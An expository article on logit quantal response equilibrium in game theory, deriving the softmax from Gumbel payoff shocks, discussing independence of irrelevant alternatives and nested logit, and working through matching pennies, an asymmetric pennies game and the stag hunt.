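# Logit quantal response equilibrium: Gumbel noise, softmax best responses and soft value functions

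## Games, noisy choice and the value of future play

Logit quantal response equilibrium is a solution concept in game theory, a rule for predicting how people will play when their decisions affect one another. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey of the California Institute of Technology introduced it in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995). In standard theory, every player takes the action with the highest expected payoff. In McKelvey and Palfrey's model, players sometimes take worse actions, but they take better ones more often, and they know that the other players do the same. The word "logit" refers to the exponential formula that turns payoffs into probabilities.

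In a game where everyone moves once, an equilibrium is a set of choice probabilities that are consistent with one another, since each player's errors change what the others should expect and therefore what they do. In a game with several moves, players must also judge what future play is worth when their own later choices will be noisy. There is more than one sensible way to do this, and the method used changes the equilibrium.

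### Strategies, best responses and Nash equilibrium

A game in normal form consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function u_i for each player i, which assigns a number to every combination of actions. The players move once, without seeing one another's choices. In matching pennies, the usual first example, two players each show a penny, heads or tails up. Player 1 keeps both pennies if they match, and player 2 keeps both if they differ. The table lists player 1's payoff first.

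| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1 shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The two payoffs in each cell add up to zero, which makes this a zero-sum game.

A player need not settle on one action. A mixed strategy σ_i is a probability distribution over player i's actions; a pure strategy is the special case that puts all the probability on a single action. Given a strategy for everyone, player i's expected payoff is the average of u_i over all combinations of actions, each weighted by its probability:

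u_i(σ) = Σ u_i(a) · σ_1(a_1) · … · σ_n(a_n),

where the sum runs over every combination a = (a_1, …, a_n). Suppose player 2 shows heads with probability q. Then heads earns player 1 an expected q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, and tails earns 1 − 2q. The advantage of heads over tails is the difference, 4q − 2.

A best response is a strategy that maximizes a player's expected payoff given the other players' strategies. Player 1's best response is heads if q is above one half and tails if q is below it. If q is exactly one half, both actions give the same expected payoff, so every mixture of them is also a best response.

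A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. No cell of the table is an equilibrium, because in every cell one player has lost a penny and would have done better by showing the other side. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads with probability one half. Against a fifty-fifty opponent, player 1 would do equally well with any mixture, so player 1's own payoffs don't determine the choice of one half. Player 1's probability has to be one half because only that makes player 2 indifferent as well.

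*Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) gives several interpretations of the probabilities. The player may really randomise, as a penalty taker in football might, or the probabilities may be other people's beliefs about a player who does not randomise. They may also be frequencies, either over many repetitions or across a large population in which each member sticks to one action.

### Where exact best responses go wrong

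As a description of behaviour, the best response is strange. If q rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the advantage of heads moves from −0.04 to +0.04, a change of less than a tenth of a penny, and player 1's probability of showing heads jumps from 0 to 1. If q then rises to 1, the advantage grows fiftyfold, from 0.04 to 2, but the probability does not change. As *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) points out, the choice between two strategies in Nash equilibrium depends only on the sign of the payoff difference, not its size.

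The other problem is that a best response gives zero probability to every inferior action, even one that is only slightly worse, so a single observation of such an action contradicts the theory. People often choose such actions. The standard example is the centipede game, devised by Robert Rosenthal. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe a version in which player A may take, which ends the game with $4 for A and $1 for B, or pass. If A passes, B may take $8 and leave A with $2, or pass back to A for a larger pot, and so on up to a last stage that both know in advance. Whoever moves last does better to take. The player before foresees this and does better to take one stage earlier, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies at every stage back to A's first move. In every Nash equilibrium, A takes immediately.

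In laboratory centipede games, fewer than one in ten players take at the first stage, although backward induction predicts that all of them will. Parco, Rapoport and Stein saw more taking when the possible payoffs ran to thousands of dollars, but the rate at the first stage was still far below the prediction. The players were not necessarily making mistakes, since some may have been generous or may have expected generosity. But a theory that gives the most common opening move a probability of zero cannot be used to weigh these explanations against each other or to account for the effect of stakes. That requires a theory in which every move has a positive probability that rises with its payoff.

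### From noisy judgement to noisy play

Psychologists had models with these two properties long before economists wanted them. In 1927, Thurstone observed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* that a person who compares the same two weights or handwriting specimens on different occasions does not always give the same verdict. He inferred that the observer's inner reaction to each specimen varies around a most common reaction, and he defined his psychological scale so that this variation follows a normal distribution. On any one occasion, the observer prefers whichever specimen happens to seem better. The verdict therefore reverses often when two specimens are close together on the scale and almost never when they are far apart.

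R. Duncan Luce's model of 1959 reached graded choice by a simpler route. In its plainest form the probability of choosing an option is that option's strength divided by the total strength of all the options. Put payoffs in the place of strengths and two defects appear, as Goeree and colleagues explain in their 2018 primer. Payoffs can be negative, and then the ratio makes no sense as a probability. And adding the same amount to every payoff, which has no strategic consequence in a game, changes the ratio: payoffs of 1 and 3 give probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, but payoffs of 11 and 13 give about 0.46 and 0.54. Exponentials cure both. The softmax, or logit choice rule, gives action a the probability

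exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b)),

with the sum over all available actions b. For two actions this comes to 1/(1 + exp(−λx)), where x is the payoff advantage of the first, so only differences matter.

The parameter λ is the precision. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely, and as λ grows without limit the rule approaches an exact best response. Its inverse, τ = 1/λ, is the temperature. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, uses λ in its definition of the equilibrium and τ in the softmax of a single learner. Other works write μ for the temperature or σ for the precision. Temperature is in the same units as payoffs, and an advantage of exactly one τ gives the better of two actions a probability of about 0.73. At λ = 0.2, where τ is 5, a payoff advantage of 5 therefore gives a probability of 0.73, while at λ = 2 the same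 advantage gives more than 0.9999. The size of λ depends on the units of payoff, so if payoffs are restated in cents instead of dollars, the same behaviour requires a λ one hundred times smaller.

In matching pennies with λ = 2, increasing q from 0.49 to 0.51 raises player 1's probability of heads from 0.48 to 0.52, whereas under exact best response it jumps from 0 to 1.

Economists took up the logit rule through Daniel McFadden, who derived it in 1974. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the Royal Swedish Academy's account of the work behind that year's economics prize, contrasts his approach with that of the psychologists, who treated individual choice as random in itself. McFadden's commuters know exactly what they want when they choose between car and bus, but the analyst can't observe part of each commuter's utility. If the unobserved parts follow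 a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the shares of commuters choosing each option take the logit form.

Randomness had meanwhile entered game theory several times, as Goeree and colleagues recount. Von Neumann's 1928 work included mixed strategies, in which players randomise deliberately, with probabilities set by the equilibrium. Reinhard Selten introduced mistakes, or "trembles", to rule out equilibria that would collapse if an opponent occasionally slipped, and then let the probability of a mistake shrink to zero. In 1973 John Harsanyi gave each player small private disturbances to payoffs, so that a player who never randomises can look random to an opponent. He too studied the limit where the disturbances vanish. Rosenthal, in 1989, kept the noise and made choice probabilities rise linearly with expected payoffs. McKelvey and Palfrey's own first analysis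 of data from the centipede game, in 1992, used errors that did not depend on payoffs.

Their 1995 paper joined these strands by taking statistical models of discrete choice, including logit, and requiring each player to respond noisily to the others' actual noisy behaviour. A companion paper, *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games* (1996), connected the idea to Harsanyi by showing its equivalence to games with perturbed payoffs. McKelvey and Palfrey's *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) extended it to games in which players move more than once, and returned to the centipede data.

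### Several moves, and what later play is worth

A game tree, or extensive form, shows who moves when. It starts at a single point, and play ends at points that give the players' payoffs. At every other point, one player moves, and each branch is an action that player can take. If a player cannot tell which of several points play has reached, those points form an information set, and the player must choose the same way at all of them. A strategy specifies how a player chooses at every point or information set where they might have to move, including those that play may never reach.

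To choose an early move in a game tree, a player needs a value for later play. At A's first move in the centipede game, taking is worth $4. Passing is worth $2 if B then takes, but if B passes, A gets another turn and could take $16, assuming the pot keeps doubling in the same pattern. If A would certainly take then, passing now is better whenever B's probability of passing exceeds one in seven. Modest noise in B's behaviour is therefore enough to overturn the backward induction argument that A should take immediately.

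Trees become unwieldy when play can go on indefinitely or return to the same situation. A Markov game (also called a stochastic game) instead describes the situation as a state. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026), citing Zachrisson (1964) and Littman (1994), presents Markov games as a multi-player extension of the Markov decision process, the standard model of one decision-maker in a changing environment. For two rival shops, the state could be the stock each has left, and the actions could be their prices this week. In each state s, the players choose actions at the same time. Their joint action a determines each player i's payoff r_i(s, a) and the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the two-player zero-sum case this way and adds a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1.

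The discount factor γ multiplies the value of a payoff once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 ten steps ahead is worth about 0.35 now, and a payoff of 1 at every step forever, starting now, is worth 10 in total. γ can be interpreted as reflecting impatience or as the probability that the game continues for another step.

A policy π_i gives the probability that player i takes each action in each state. The usual restriction is to Markov policies, which depend only on the current state. If neither noise nor attitudes to risk affect how a player values payoffs, the player's total is the expected discounted sum of r_i over all steps. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) starts with this definition, then adds both noise and risk attitudes. A finite game tree in which everyone sees all earlier moves can be described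 the same way, with each node as a state, and γ can equal 1 because play must end.

The action value Q_i(s, a) combines present and future. It is the payoff now plus the continuation value, the worth to player i of the state that comes next:

Q_i(s, a) = r_i(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_i(s′),

with the sum over possible next states s′. Since a player controls only its own part of the joint action, it averages this quantity over the other players' policies to get a value for each action of its own. A logit player then applies the softmax to those averages. In matching pennies nothing follows the single move, V is zero, and Q is just the expected payoff from the earlier calculation.

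The rest depends on V, which the formula leaves undefined. For a player who never errs, the value of a state is the value of the best action there. For a noisy player, it can be defined in more than one way. Suppose A, on reaching the third stage of the centipede, will take the $16 with probability 0.8 and otherwise pass to a B who is sure to take, leaving A with $8. A could value that stage at $14.40, the average payoff, or at $16, by assuming no error once there. A could even value it above $16, if A also values the momentary moods that lead to passing. McKelvey and Palfrey's 1998 equilibrium uses the average, since it treats a player's later self as one more noisy player, while *Blind Inverse Game Theory* includes a term for the randomness of play in V itself.

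## How Gumbel noise turns a best response into a softmax

McFadden's derivation for commuters also applies to a player in a game. When the other players' strategies are fixed, each action a has a single expected payoff u(a). The model adds an independent random shock ε(a) to each payoff. The player sees every total u(a) + ε(a) and takes the action with the largest one, which is an exact best response to the payoffs with shocks included. An observer who knows the expected payoffs but not the shocks can predict only the probability of each action. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, these probabilities are a softmax of the expected payoffs.

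A Gumbel shock is at most x with probability exp(−exp(−(x − m)/τ)), where m sets the location and τ the scale. Its mean is m + 0.577τ and its standard deviation is about 1.28τ (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021, *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions*). Setting m = −0.577τ centres the distribution at mean zero. In the older literature, psychologists called the distribution "double exponential", and McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, called it "Weibull", which now usually means a different distribution.

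### The derivation

Let w(a) = exp(u(a)/τ), and let W be the sum of w(b) over all actions b. The softmax with λ = 1/τ is then w(a)/W. We need to show that this is the probability that a has the largest total.

The total for action a is at most t when its shock is at most t − u(a). Let z = exp(−(t − m)/τ), a positive number that shrinks as t grows. The payoff then separates from everything else:

P(total of a ≤ t) = exp(−exp(−(t − u(a) − m)/τ)) = exp(−w(a)z).

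Differentiating with respect to t gives the density of a's total, (1/τ) w(a) z exp(−w(a)z). For a to win with a total of t, every other total must lie below t. The shocks are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and each rival b contributes a factor exp(−w(b)z). The exponents add up to −Wz. Integrating over every value that a's total could take gives

p(a) = ∫ (1/τ) w(a) z exp(−Wz) dt, with t running from −∞ to ∞.

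A small increase dt in t lowers z by (z/τ)dt, so the integral becomes simpler in z:

p(a) = ∫ w(a) exp(−Wz) dz = w(a)/W, with z running from 0 to ∞.

The location m drops out because adding the same constant to every shock doesn't change which total is largest. *Discrete Choice with Random Utility* (Mukoyama, 2019) carries out the same integration for centred shocks of any scale.

The substitution has a physical interpretation: if events arrive at random at a rate w, then exp(−wz) is the probability that none has arrived by time z. A larger total corresponds to a smaller z, so the action with the largest total is the one whose event arrives first. Huijben and colleagues illustrate this with a scientific poster that attracts on average eight students and two professors an hour. The first visitor is a student with probability 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8, the students' share of the total rate, just as p(a)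 is a's share of W. Programmers use the result in reverse to sample from a softmax, by adding Gumbel noise to each score and keeping the largest. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) points out that this takes one pass through the options and never requires W.

With two actions, only the difference between the shocks matters. If the first action has a payoff advantage of x, it wins whenever ε(2) − ε(1) is below x. By the general result this has the probability already given for two actions,

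1/(1 + exp(−x/τ)).

Since this holds for every x, it gives the cumulative distribution of the difference, known as the logistic distribution. Unlike the distribution of a single Gumbel shock, it is symmetric about zero.

### The size of the winning total

The largest total is at most t when all of them are, and multiplying the probabilities gives exp(−Wz). Written out in terms of t, this is

exp(−exp(−(t − m − τ log W)/τ)),

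which is again a Gumbel distribution with scale τ, moved to the right by τ log W. If the shocks are centred, the expected maximum is therefore

τ log W = τ log Σ exp(u(a)/τ).

This is the log-sum-exp of the payoffs.

Stopping the earlier integral at t instead of infinity gives the probability that a wins with a total of at most t, which is (w(a)/W) · exp(−Wz). The first factor is the probability that a wins and the second is the probability that the maximum is at most t, so which action wins is independent of the winning total. *A\* Sampling* (Maddison, Tarlow and Minka, 2014) derives a slightly more general version of this result. In the poster example, knowing when the first visitor arrives doesn't help predict whether the visitor is a student or a professor. An action with a high payoff wins more often than one with a low payoff, but its winning totals have the same distribution. The weaker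 action needs a larger shock to win, and with Gumbel noise the larger shock exactly makes up for the lower payoff.

It follows that the average winning total is τ log W whichever action wins. Subtract the payoff, and what remains is the average shock to an action on the occasions when the player chooses it:

E[ε(a) | a wins] = τ log W − u(a) = −τ log p(a).

The last step uses log p(a) = u(a)/τ − log W. The rarer the choice, the larger the shock behind it.

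Take three actions with payoffs 1, 0.5 and 0, and let τ = 1. Then W = 2.718 + 1.649 + 1 = 5.367.

| Payoff | Probability | Mean shock when it wins | Mean total when it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.506 | 0.680 | 1.680 |
| 0.5 | 0.307 | 1.180 | 1.680 |
| 0 | 0.186 | 1.680 | 1.680 |

Without the shocks, the player's average payoff is 0.506 · 1 + 0.307 · 0.5, or about 0.660. The log-sum-exp, which includes the shocks, is 1.680. The difference of 1.020 is the mean selected shock, the average of the third column weighted by the probabilities. Every shock has a mean of zero before the choice, but the player tends to pick actions whose shocks are high. A player who had to commit before seeing any shocks would take the best action and expect a payoff of 1. Choosing after seeing them lowers the average payoff without shocks by 0.340 but adds an average of 1.020 from the shocks.

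The same decision is thus worth 1.680 if the shocks count as part of the player's payoff and 0.660 if they don't. Valuing every later decision with the shocks included leads to the soft Bellman equation used in reinforcement learning. The difference between the two values is the entropy of the three probabilities. A player with no shocks who maximises mean payoff plus entropy arrives at the same softmax, as Galichon (2026) notes in *The role of entropy in the logit model*.

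Galichon also explains why the slope of the log-sum-exp with respect to u(a) is p(a). If u(a) rises by a small amount δ, the player gains δ whenever they would have chosen action a anyway, which happens with probability p(a). In a few other cases the player switches to a, but only from an action that was almost as good, so those gains are negligible. In the example, raising the top payoff from 1 to 1.01 raises the log-sum-exp by 0.0051, roughly half as much as the payoff.

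The noise scale τ affects both the choice probabilities and the log-sum-exp. At τ = 0.1, the best action has a probability of 0.993 and the log-sum-exp is 1.001, barely more than the best payoff. At τ = 10, the three probabilities lie between 0.32 and 0.35, and the log-sum-exp is 11.5, nearly all of which comes from the shocks. Mukoyama proves that as τ shrinks to zero, actions tied for best share the probability equally.

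### What other noise gives

These results depend on the shocks having a Gumbel distribution. Thurstone's shocks were normal, and for two actions they give the probit rule, in which the probability of choosing the better one is Φ(x/(σ√2)), where x is the difference in value, σ is the standard deviation of each shock and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. With three or more actions, the probabilities have no closed formula. The identity for selected shocks also fails, as Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2021) show in *Some Remarks on CCP-based Estimators of Dynamic Models*. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0 and their normal shocks have a standard deviation of 0.71. The winner's value plus its shock then averages 1.14 when the better action wins but only 0.76 when the worse one does. Normal shocks have thin tails, so when the worse action wins, it usually wins narrowly.

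For choices between two options, the normal and Gumbel models make almost the same predictions, as Luce showed in a 1959 table comparing his rule with Thurstone's. He then asked which shocks would reproduce his rule exactly, and Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley found that Gumbel shocks do. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that no other independent, identically distributed shocks do so when there are three or more options. His result requires Luce's rule to hold for all payoffs, both for the full set of options and for every smaller set of them. McFadden had independently proved a version that needed an extra assumption about the noise.

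Choices between two actions are not enough to prove this. If Gumbel shocks are added to the costs of actions instead of their payoffs, the noise in payoffs follows a reflected Gumbel distribution, with its long tail on the left. The difference between two shocks is still logistic, so every two-way choice has the same probabilities as before, but three-way choices differ. The table compares the noise distributions for payoffs of 1, 0.5 and 0, with the same variance throughout. The last two columns give the odds of the best action against the middle one, first as the only two options and then with the third present.

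| Noise | Three probabilities | Odds, two options | Odds, three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Reversed Gumbel | 0.540, 0.307, 0.153 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Normal | 0.502, 0.313, 0.184 | 1.55 | 1.60 |

Only Gumbel noise leaves the odds unchanged. Normal noise nevertheless gives probabilities so close to the softmax that it would take a great deal of data to tell them apart. The difference is much larger in the tails. When one of two actions is better by 10τ, a logit player takes the worse one about once in 22,000 choices, while normal shocks of equal variance would produce that mistake less than once in 50 million. Predictions about very rare moves therefore depend heavily on the assumed shape of the noise.

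Yellott found a more intuitive reason why the Gumbel distribution is special. Suppose someone chooses between coffee, tea and milk, and is then offered k identical servings of each. The probability of choosing coffee should presumably not depend on k. If every serving gets its own shock, the best of the k coffees has the largest of k shocks. The maximum of k Gumbel shocks has the same distribution as a single shock, shifted up by τ log k. This shift is the same for all three drinks, so the choice probabilities don't change. Yellott proved that no other distribution guarantees this. With normal shocks, the largest of k varies less and less as k grows, so the probability of choosing the favourite drink rises toward one.

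The converse assumes that the shocks are independent. Yellott points out that adding the same random term to every total changes no choice, so many models with correlated shocks make identical predictions. Softmax behaviour therefore does not prove that the noise is Gumbel. Three-way choices also do not identify every kind of noise. Yellott had conjectured that they might, but later published a counterexample with two other distributions, which does not affect the Gumbel result.

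### What the softmax assumes about payoffs

Adding a constant to every payoff leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so a difference of one dollar has the same effect between small prizes as between enormous ones. Multiplying every payoff by a constant has the same effect as multiplying λ by it. If the payoffs double to 2, 1 and 0 while τ stays at 1, the probability of the best action rises from 0.506 to 0.665, as it would if the payoffs stayed the same and τ fell to one half. Choice data alone therefore can't separate the scale of the payoffs from λ. The softmax predicts more accurate play at higher stakes only if the shocks do not grow along with the payoffs. The formula also requires the shocks to have the same scale for every action, because with unequal scales, as Huijben and colleagues note, the probabilities no longer have a closed formula.

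The strongest assumption concerns third options. Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels W:

p(a)/p(b) = exp((u(a) − u(b))/τ).

No other action appears on the right-hand side. This property, which Luce took as his axiom, is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the three-action example, the odds of the best action against the middle one are 1.65. Removing the third action changes their probabilities to 0.622 and 0.378 but leaves the odds the same. Although the property is sometimes clearly wrong, it is useful in practice. An analyst can estimate how people value the features of existing products and then forecast demand for a new one, as the University of Chicago's *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) explains.

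Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that the rule assigns too much probability to options that people regard as near copies of each other. The usual illustration is McFadden's red bus and blue bus. In the version in Bierlaire's *Nested logit*, a car and a bus take equally long and the payoff depends only on travel time, so each has a probability of one half. Suppose half the buses are then painted red and the other half blue, and the two colours are listed as separate options. All three options have the same payoff, so the softmax gives each a probability of one third, and the share of commuters who go by bus rises from one half to two thirds. Since only the colour of the buses has changed, one would expect the car to keep its half and each colour of bus to get a quarter.

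The error comes from giving the two buses separate, independent shocks, even though a commuter who dislikes buses this morning dislikes both colours. With independent and identically distributed shocks of any shape, not just Gumbel, three options with equal payoffs are each chosen one third of the time, and McFadden warned in 1976 that a simple probit has the same defect. Games have the same problem when two actions differ in name only. If the rules of matching pennies list "heads with the left hand" and "heads with the right hand" as separate actions, a logit player facing a fifty-fifty opponent shows heads two thirds of the time. Exact best response avoids this problem because splitting an action in two doesn't raise its payoff.

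Nested logit repairs the rule by grouping similar options into nests and letting the shocks within a nest move together. A number κ between 0 and 1 measures how separate the options in a nest are, and the correlation between their shocks is 1 − κ². The choice then behaves as if it had two stages. The value of a nest is a log-sum-exp of its members at the lower temperature κτ:

I = κτ log Σ exp(u(a)/(κτ)).

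A softmax at temperature τ over these values selects the nest, and a softmax at κτ selects an option within it. If the two buses are in one nest and the car is in another, with all payoffs zero, the bus nest is worth κτ log 2 and the probability of going by bus is 2^κ/(1 + 2^κ). This is two thirds at κ = 1, the ordinary softmax, and 0.586 at κ = 0.5, and it falls to one half as κ approaches zero. The odds between two options in the same nest still do not depend on the other options, but the odds between the car and the red bus now depend on whether there is a blue bus.

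The analyst has to decide in advance which options belong together. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, used a less restrictive model with correlated normal shocks and proposed an estimation method that the computers of the time could handle. Two years earlier, McFadden had judged such models impractical for more than four options. The simple softmax is still used despite its known defect, largely because it requires neither the grouping nor the extra computation.

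## Logit quantal response equilibrium in one-shot games

The softmax turns expected payoffs into choice probabilities, but in a game the expected payoffs themselves depend on the other players' probabilities. A logit quantal response equilibrium is a set of mixed strategies, one per player, for which all these calculations agree. For every player i and every action a,

σ_i(a) = exp(λu_i(a, σ_−i)) / Σ exp(λu_i(b, σ_−i)),

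where σ_−i stands for the strategies of everyone except i, u_i(a, σ_−i) is player i's expected payoff from a against those strategies, and the sum runs over all of i's actions b. The strategies appear on both sides, so the formula does not give the answer directly. It is a system of equations, one for each action of each player.

In this equilibrium, players make mistakes and have accurate beliefs about how often the others make each mistake. They don't see each other's shocks, but they know the resulting choice probabilities, so even years of such play wouldn't contradict their beliefs. Goeree and colleagues call these noisy choices "better responses".

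McKelvey and Palfrey proved that every finite game has such an equilibrium. Given a profile of mixed strategies, one for each player, we can compute each action's expected payoff and apply the softmax to get a new profile, the logit response to the old one. This function is continuous because expected payoffs change continuously with the probabilities, and the softmax changes continuously with the payoffs. The set of all mixed-strategy profiles is closed, bounded and convex (an average of two profiles is also a profile). Brouwer's theorem states that a continuous function from such a set into itself has at least one fixed point, a point that the function leaves unchanged. Here a fixed point is a profile that is its own logit response, which is the definition of the equilibrium. The theorem does not apply directly to exact best responses, because they can jump from one action to another when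 payoffs change only slightly.

### Matching pennies with unequal prizes

Jack Ochs used the following game in an experiment published in 1995, and James Bland's *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium* works through its equations. Row's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

As in ordinary matching pennies, Row wants to match and Column wants to avoid it, but one of Row's two prizes is four times the other. Let p be the probability of Up and q the probability of Left. Up earns Row 4q and Down earns 1 − q, so the advantage of Up is 5q − 1. Left earns Column 1 − p and Right earns p, so the advantage of Left is 1 − 2p. In the Nash equilibrium both advantages are zero, which gives p = 0.5 and q = 0.2. In a logit equilibrium,

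p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(5q − 1))) and q = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(1 − 2p))).

Let λ = 1 and suppose Column starts by choosing Left with probability q = 0.5. Row's logit response is to choose Up with probability p = 0.818. Column responds by lowering q to 0.346, which makes Up less attractive, so Row lowers p to 0.675. Column then raises q to 0.413, Row raises p to 0.744, and Column lowers q to 0.380. The swings shrink until p is about 0.722 and q about 0.391, where each is the logit response to the other.

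Both players still earn less than they could. Column averages 0.55 but would win with probability 0.72 by always choosing Right. Row averages 1.30 but could get 1.56 by always choosing Up. Both still do better than in the Nash equilibrium, where Row averages 0.80 and Column 0.50. This is possible because the game is not zero-sum. With noise, Row chooses Up more often than in the Nash equilibrium, and a match on Up is worth four times as much to Row as a match on Down.

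The prize of 4 makes Row choose Up more often, which seems natural but contradicts Nash equilibrium. The next table changes only that prize.

| Row's payoff at (Up, Left) | Nash: Up, Left | Logit at λ = 1: Up, Left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.722, 0.391 |
| 9 | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.894, 0.313 |

In the Nash equilibrium, Row's probabilities must make Column indifferent, and Column's payoffs are the same in all three games. Row therefore chooses Up half the time in every game, and only Column's probabilities change. In the logit equilibrium, a larger prize increases the advantage of Up for any given q, so Row chooses Up more often. Column reacts by choosing Left less often, which reduces the increase but cannot cancel it. If Row chose Up no more often than before, Column would have no reason to choose Left less, and Up would then be more attractive than before. Economists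 call Row's more frequent choice of Up the own-payoff effect, and laboratory subjects show it.

### Results that do not need the logit formula

The argument for the own-payoff effect never used exponentials. It needed only that a player chooses an action more often when its payoff rises. In their 2005 paper, Goeree and colleagues turned this observation into a more general theory. They call a response function regular if it satisfies four axioms:

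- Interiority: every action has a positive probability.
- Continuity: the probabilities are continuous and differentiable functions of the expected payoffs.
- Responsiveness: if the payoff of one action rises and the others stay the same, the probability of that action rises.
- Monotonicity: an action with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability.

A regular QRE is a fixed point of regular response functions, and since these are continuous, Brouwer's theorem again guarantees that one exists. In games like the one above, responsiveness also implies that the equilibrium is unique for given response functions. Row's probability of Up increases with q and Column's probability of Left decreases with p, so the two response curves cross only once.

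Monotonicity alone limits where the crossing can be. If p were below 0.5, Left would be Column's better action, so q would be above 0.5. Up would then be better for Row, so p would be above 0.5, which is a contradiction. Similar reasoning shows that q must lie between 0.2 and 0.5. Every regular QRE of the worked game therefore lies in a rectangle that covers 15 per cent of the possible combinations of p and q. The logit equilibria form a curve inside this rectangle if both players have the same λ, and fill it if each player can have a separate λ.

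The softmax satisfies all four axioms, as does any response function produced by adding independent, identically distributed shocks to payoffs, provided the shocks can take any value. But many regular response functions do not come from additive shocks. With additive shocks from any distribution, only payoff differences matter. Goeree and colleagues doubt this is realistic when the size of errors depends on the size of payoffs, since a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies and common in one about hundreds of dollars. For positive payoffs, they suggest a power rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to its payoff raised to the power λ. This rule is Luce's ratio with a precision parameter, and it corresponds to shocks that multiply payoffs instead of adding to them. Changing the units of all payoffs leaves its probabilities the same.

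Additive shocks also imply that an action can never become more likely because a rival action has improved. To show that the axioms do not require this either, Goeree and colleagues constructed a rule for three actions that gives action 1 a weight of

exp(u(1)) / (1 + u(2)² + u(3)²),

with corresponding weights for the other two, and divides each weight by their sum. Let actions 1 and 2 be worth 1 and 0. If the payoff of action 3 rises from −1 to −0.5, the probability of action 3 rises, as responsiveness requires, but the probability of action 1 also rises, from 0.724 to 0.744. Nobody has proposed this formula as a description of real people. It does show that the axioms cover more than the random-utility model from which the softmax came.

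Not every model with additive shocks satisfies the axioms. Suppose three actions have payoffs of 1, 2 and 3, and their shocks are normal with variances of 10, 0.01 and 0.01. The player then chooses the worst action about a quarter of the time, because its shock is sometimes very large, but almost never chooses the middle one. This violates monotonicity. Goeree and colleagues prove that such violations cannot occur if the shocks are interchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when they are swapped. Some such restriction is necessary. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) pointed out in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that without one, the theory can accommodate any behaviour in any game.

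### How the equilibria change with λ

In the worked game there is exactly one logit equilibrium for each λ.

| λ | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.657 | 0.461 |
| 1 | 0.722 | 0.391 |
| 2 | 0.719 | 0.294 |
| 5 | 0.626 | 0.221 |
| 10 | 0.568 | 0.205 |
| ∞ (Nash) | 0.500 | 0.200 |

Row's probability of Up is one half at λ = 0, rises to about 0.73, and then returns toward one half as λ grows large. At low λ, Row already responds to the large prize, while Column, facing smaller payoff differences, still plays almost at random. As λ grows, Column chooses Right more often, which shrinks the advantage of Up. Near λ = 1.4, the shrinking advantage begins to outweigh Row's greater precision, and the probability of Up falls.

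One point on this path can be solved exactly. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, add to the four axioms the requirements that both players use the same response function and that it depend only on payoff differences, not on the names of the actions. The player with more at stake must then choose their better action more often. Row has more at stake at the beginning of the path and Column has more near the end, so at some point between them the stakes, 5q − 1 for Row and 2p − 1 for Column, are equal. Both players choose their better action with the same probability there, so p = 1 − q, which gives p = 5/7 and q = 2/7. Logit players reach this point at λ = (7/3) log(5/2), about 2.14, but the path for any other noise that meets these requirements also passes through it.

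Other games can have several equilibria at the same λ, but only one when λ is small enough. For such λ, the logit responses to any two different strategy profiles are closer together than the profiles themselves. This can't hold for two different equilibria, because each equilibrium is its own logit response.

For an example with more than one equilibrium, take the stag hunt in *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium*. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Stag pays 4 if both choose it and 0 otherwise, and hare pays a fixed amount a, between 0 and 4, whatever the other does. Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium and so is both hunting hare. There is also a mixed one in which each chooses stag with probability a/4. In any logit equilibrium the hunters have the same probability s of choosing stag, with

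s = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(4s − a))).

Let a = 1. One solution of this equation starts at s = 0.5 when λ = 0 and rises toward 1 as λ increases. It is the only solution until λ reaches about 3.59, above which there are two more. At λ = 5, these are s = 0.171 and s = 0.008. As λ increases, the larger one approaches the mixed Nash equilibrium at 0.25 and the smaller one approaches the hare equilibrium at 0. The two solutions meet at λ = 3.59, so they form a single curve that runs from one of these equilibria to the other and turns around at that value.

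Bland and Turocy (2024) explain in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* that the same pattern holds in almost all games. For a typical λ, the number of logit equilibria is odd. One curve of equilibria, the principal branch, starts from uniform play at λ = 0 and leads to a single Nash equilibrium. Any other curve joins two Nash equilibria and has to turn back somewhere. The principal branch can also turn back toward lower λ before it continues to higher λ. Players whose precision rose steadily could not follow it around such a bend and would have to jump to a different equilibrium.

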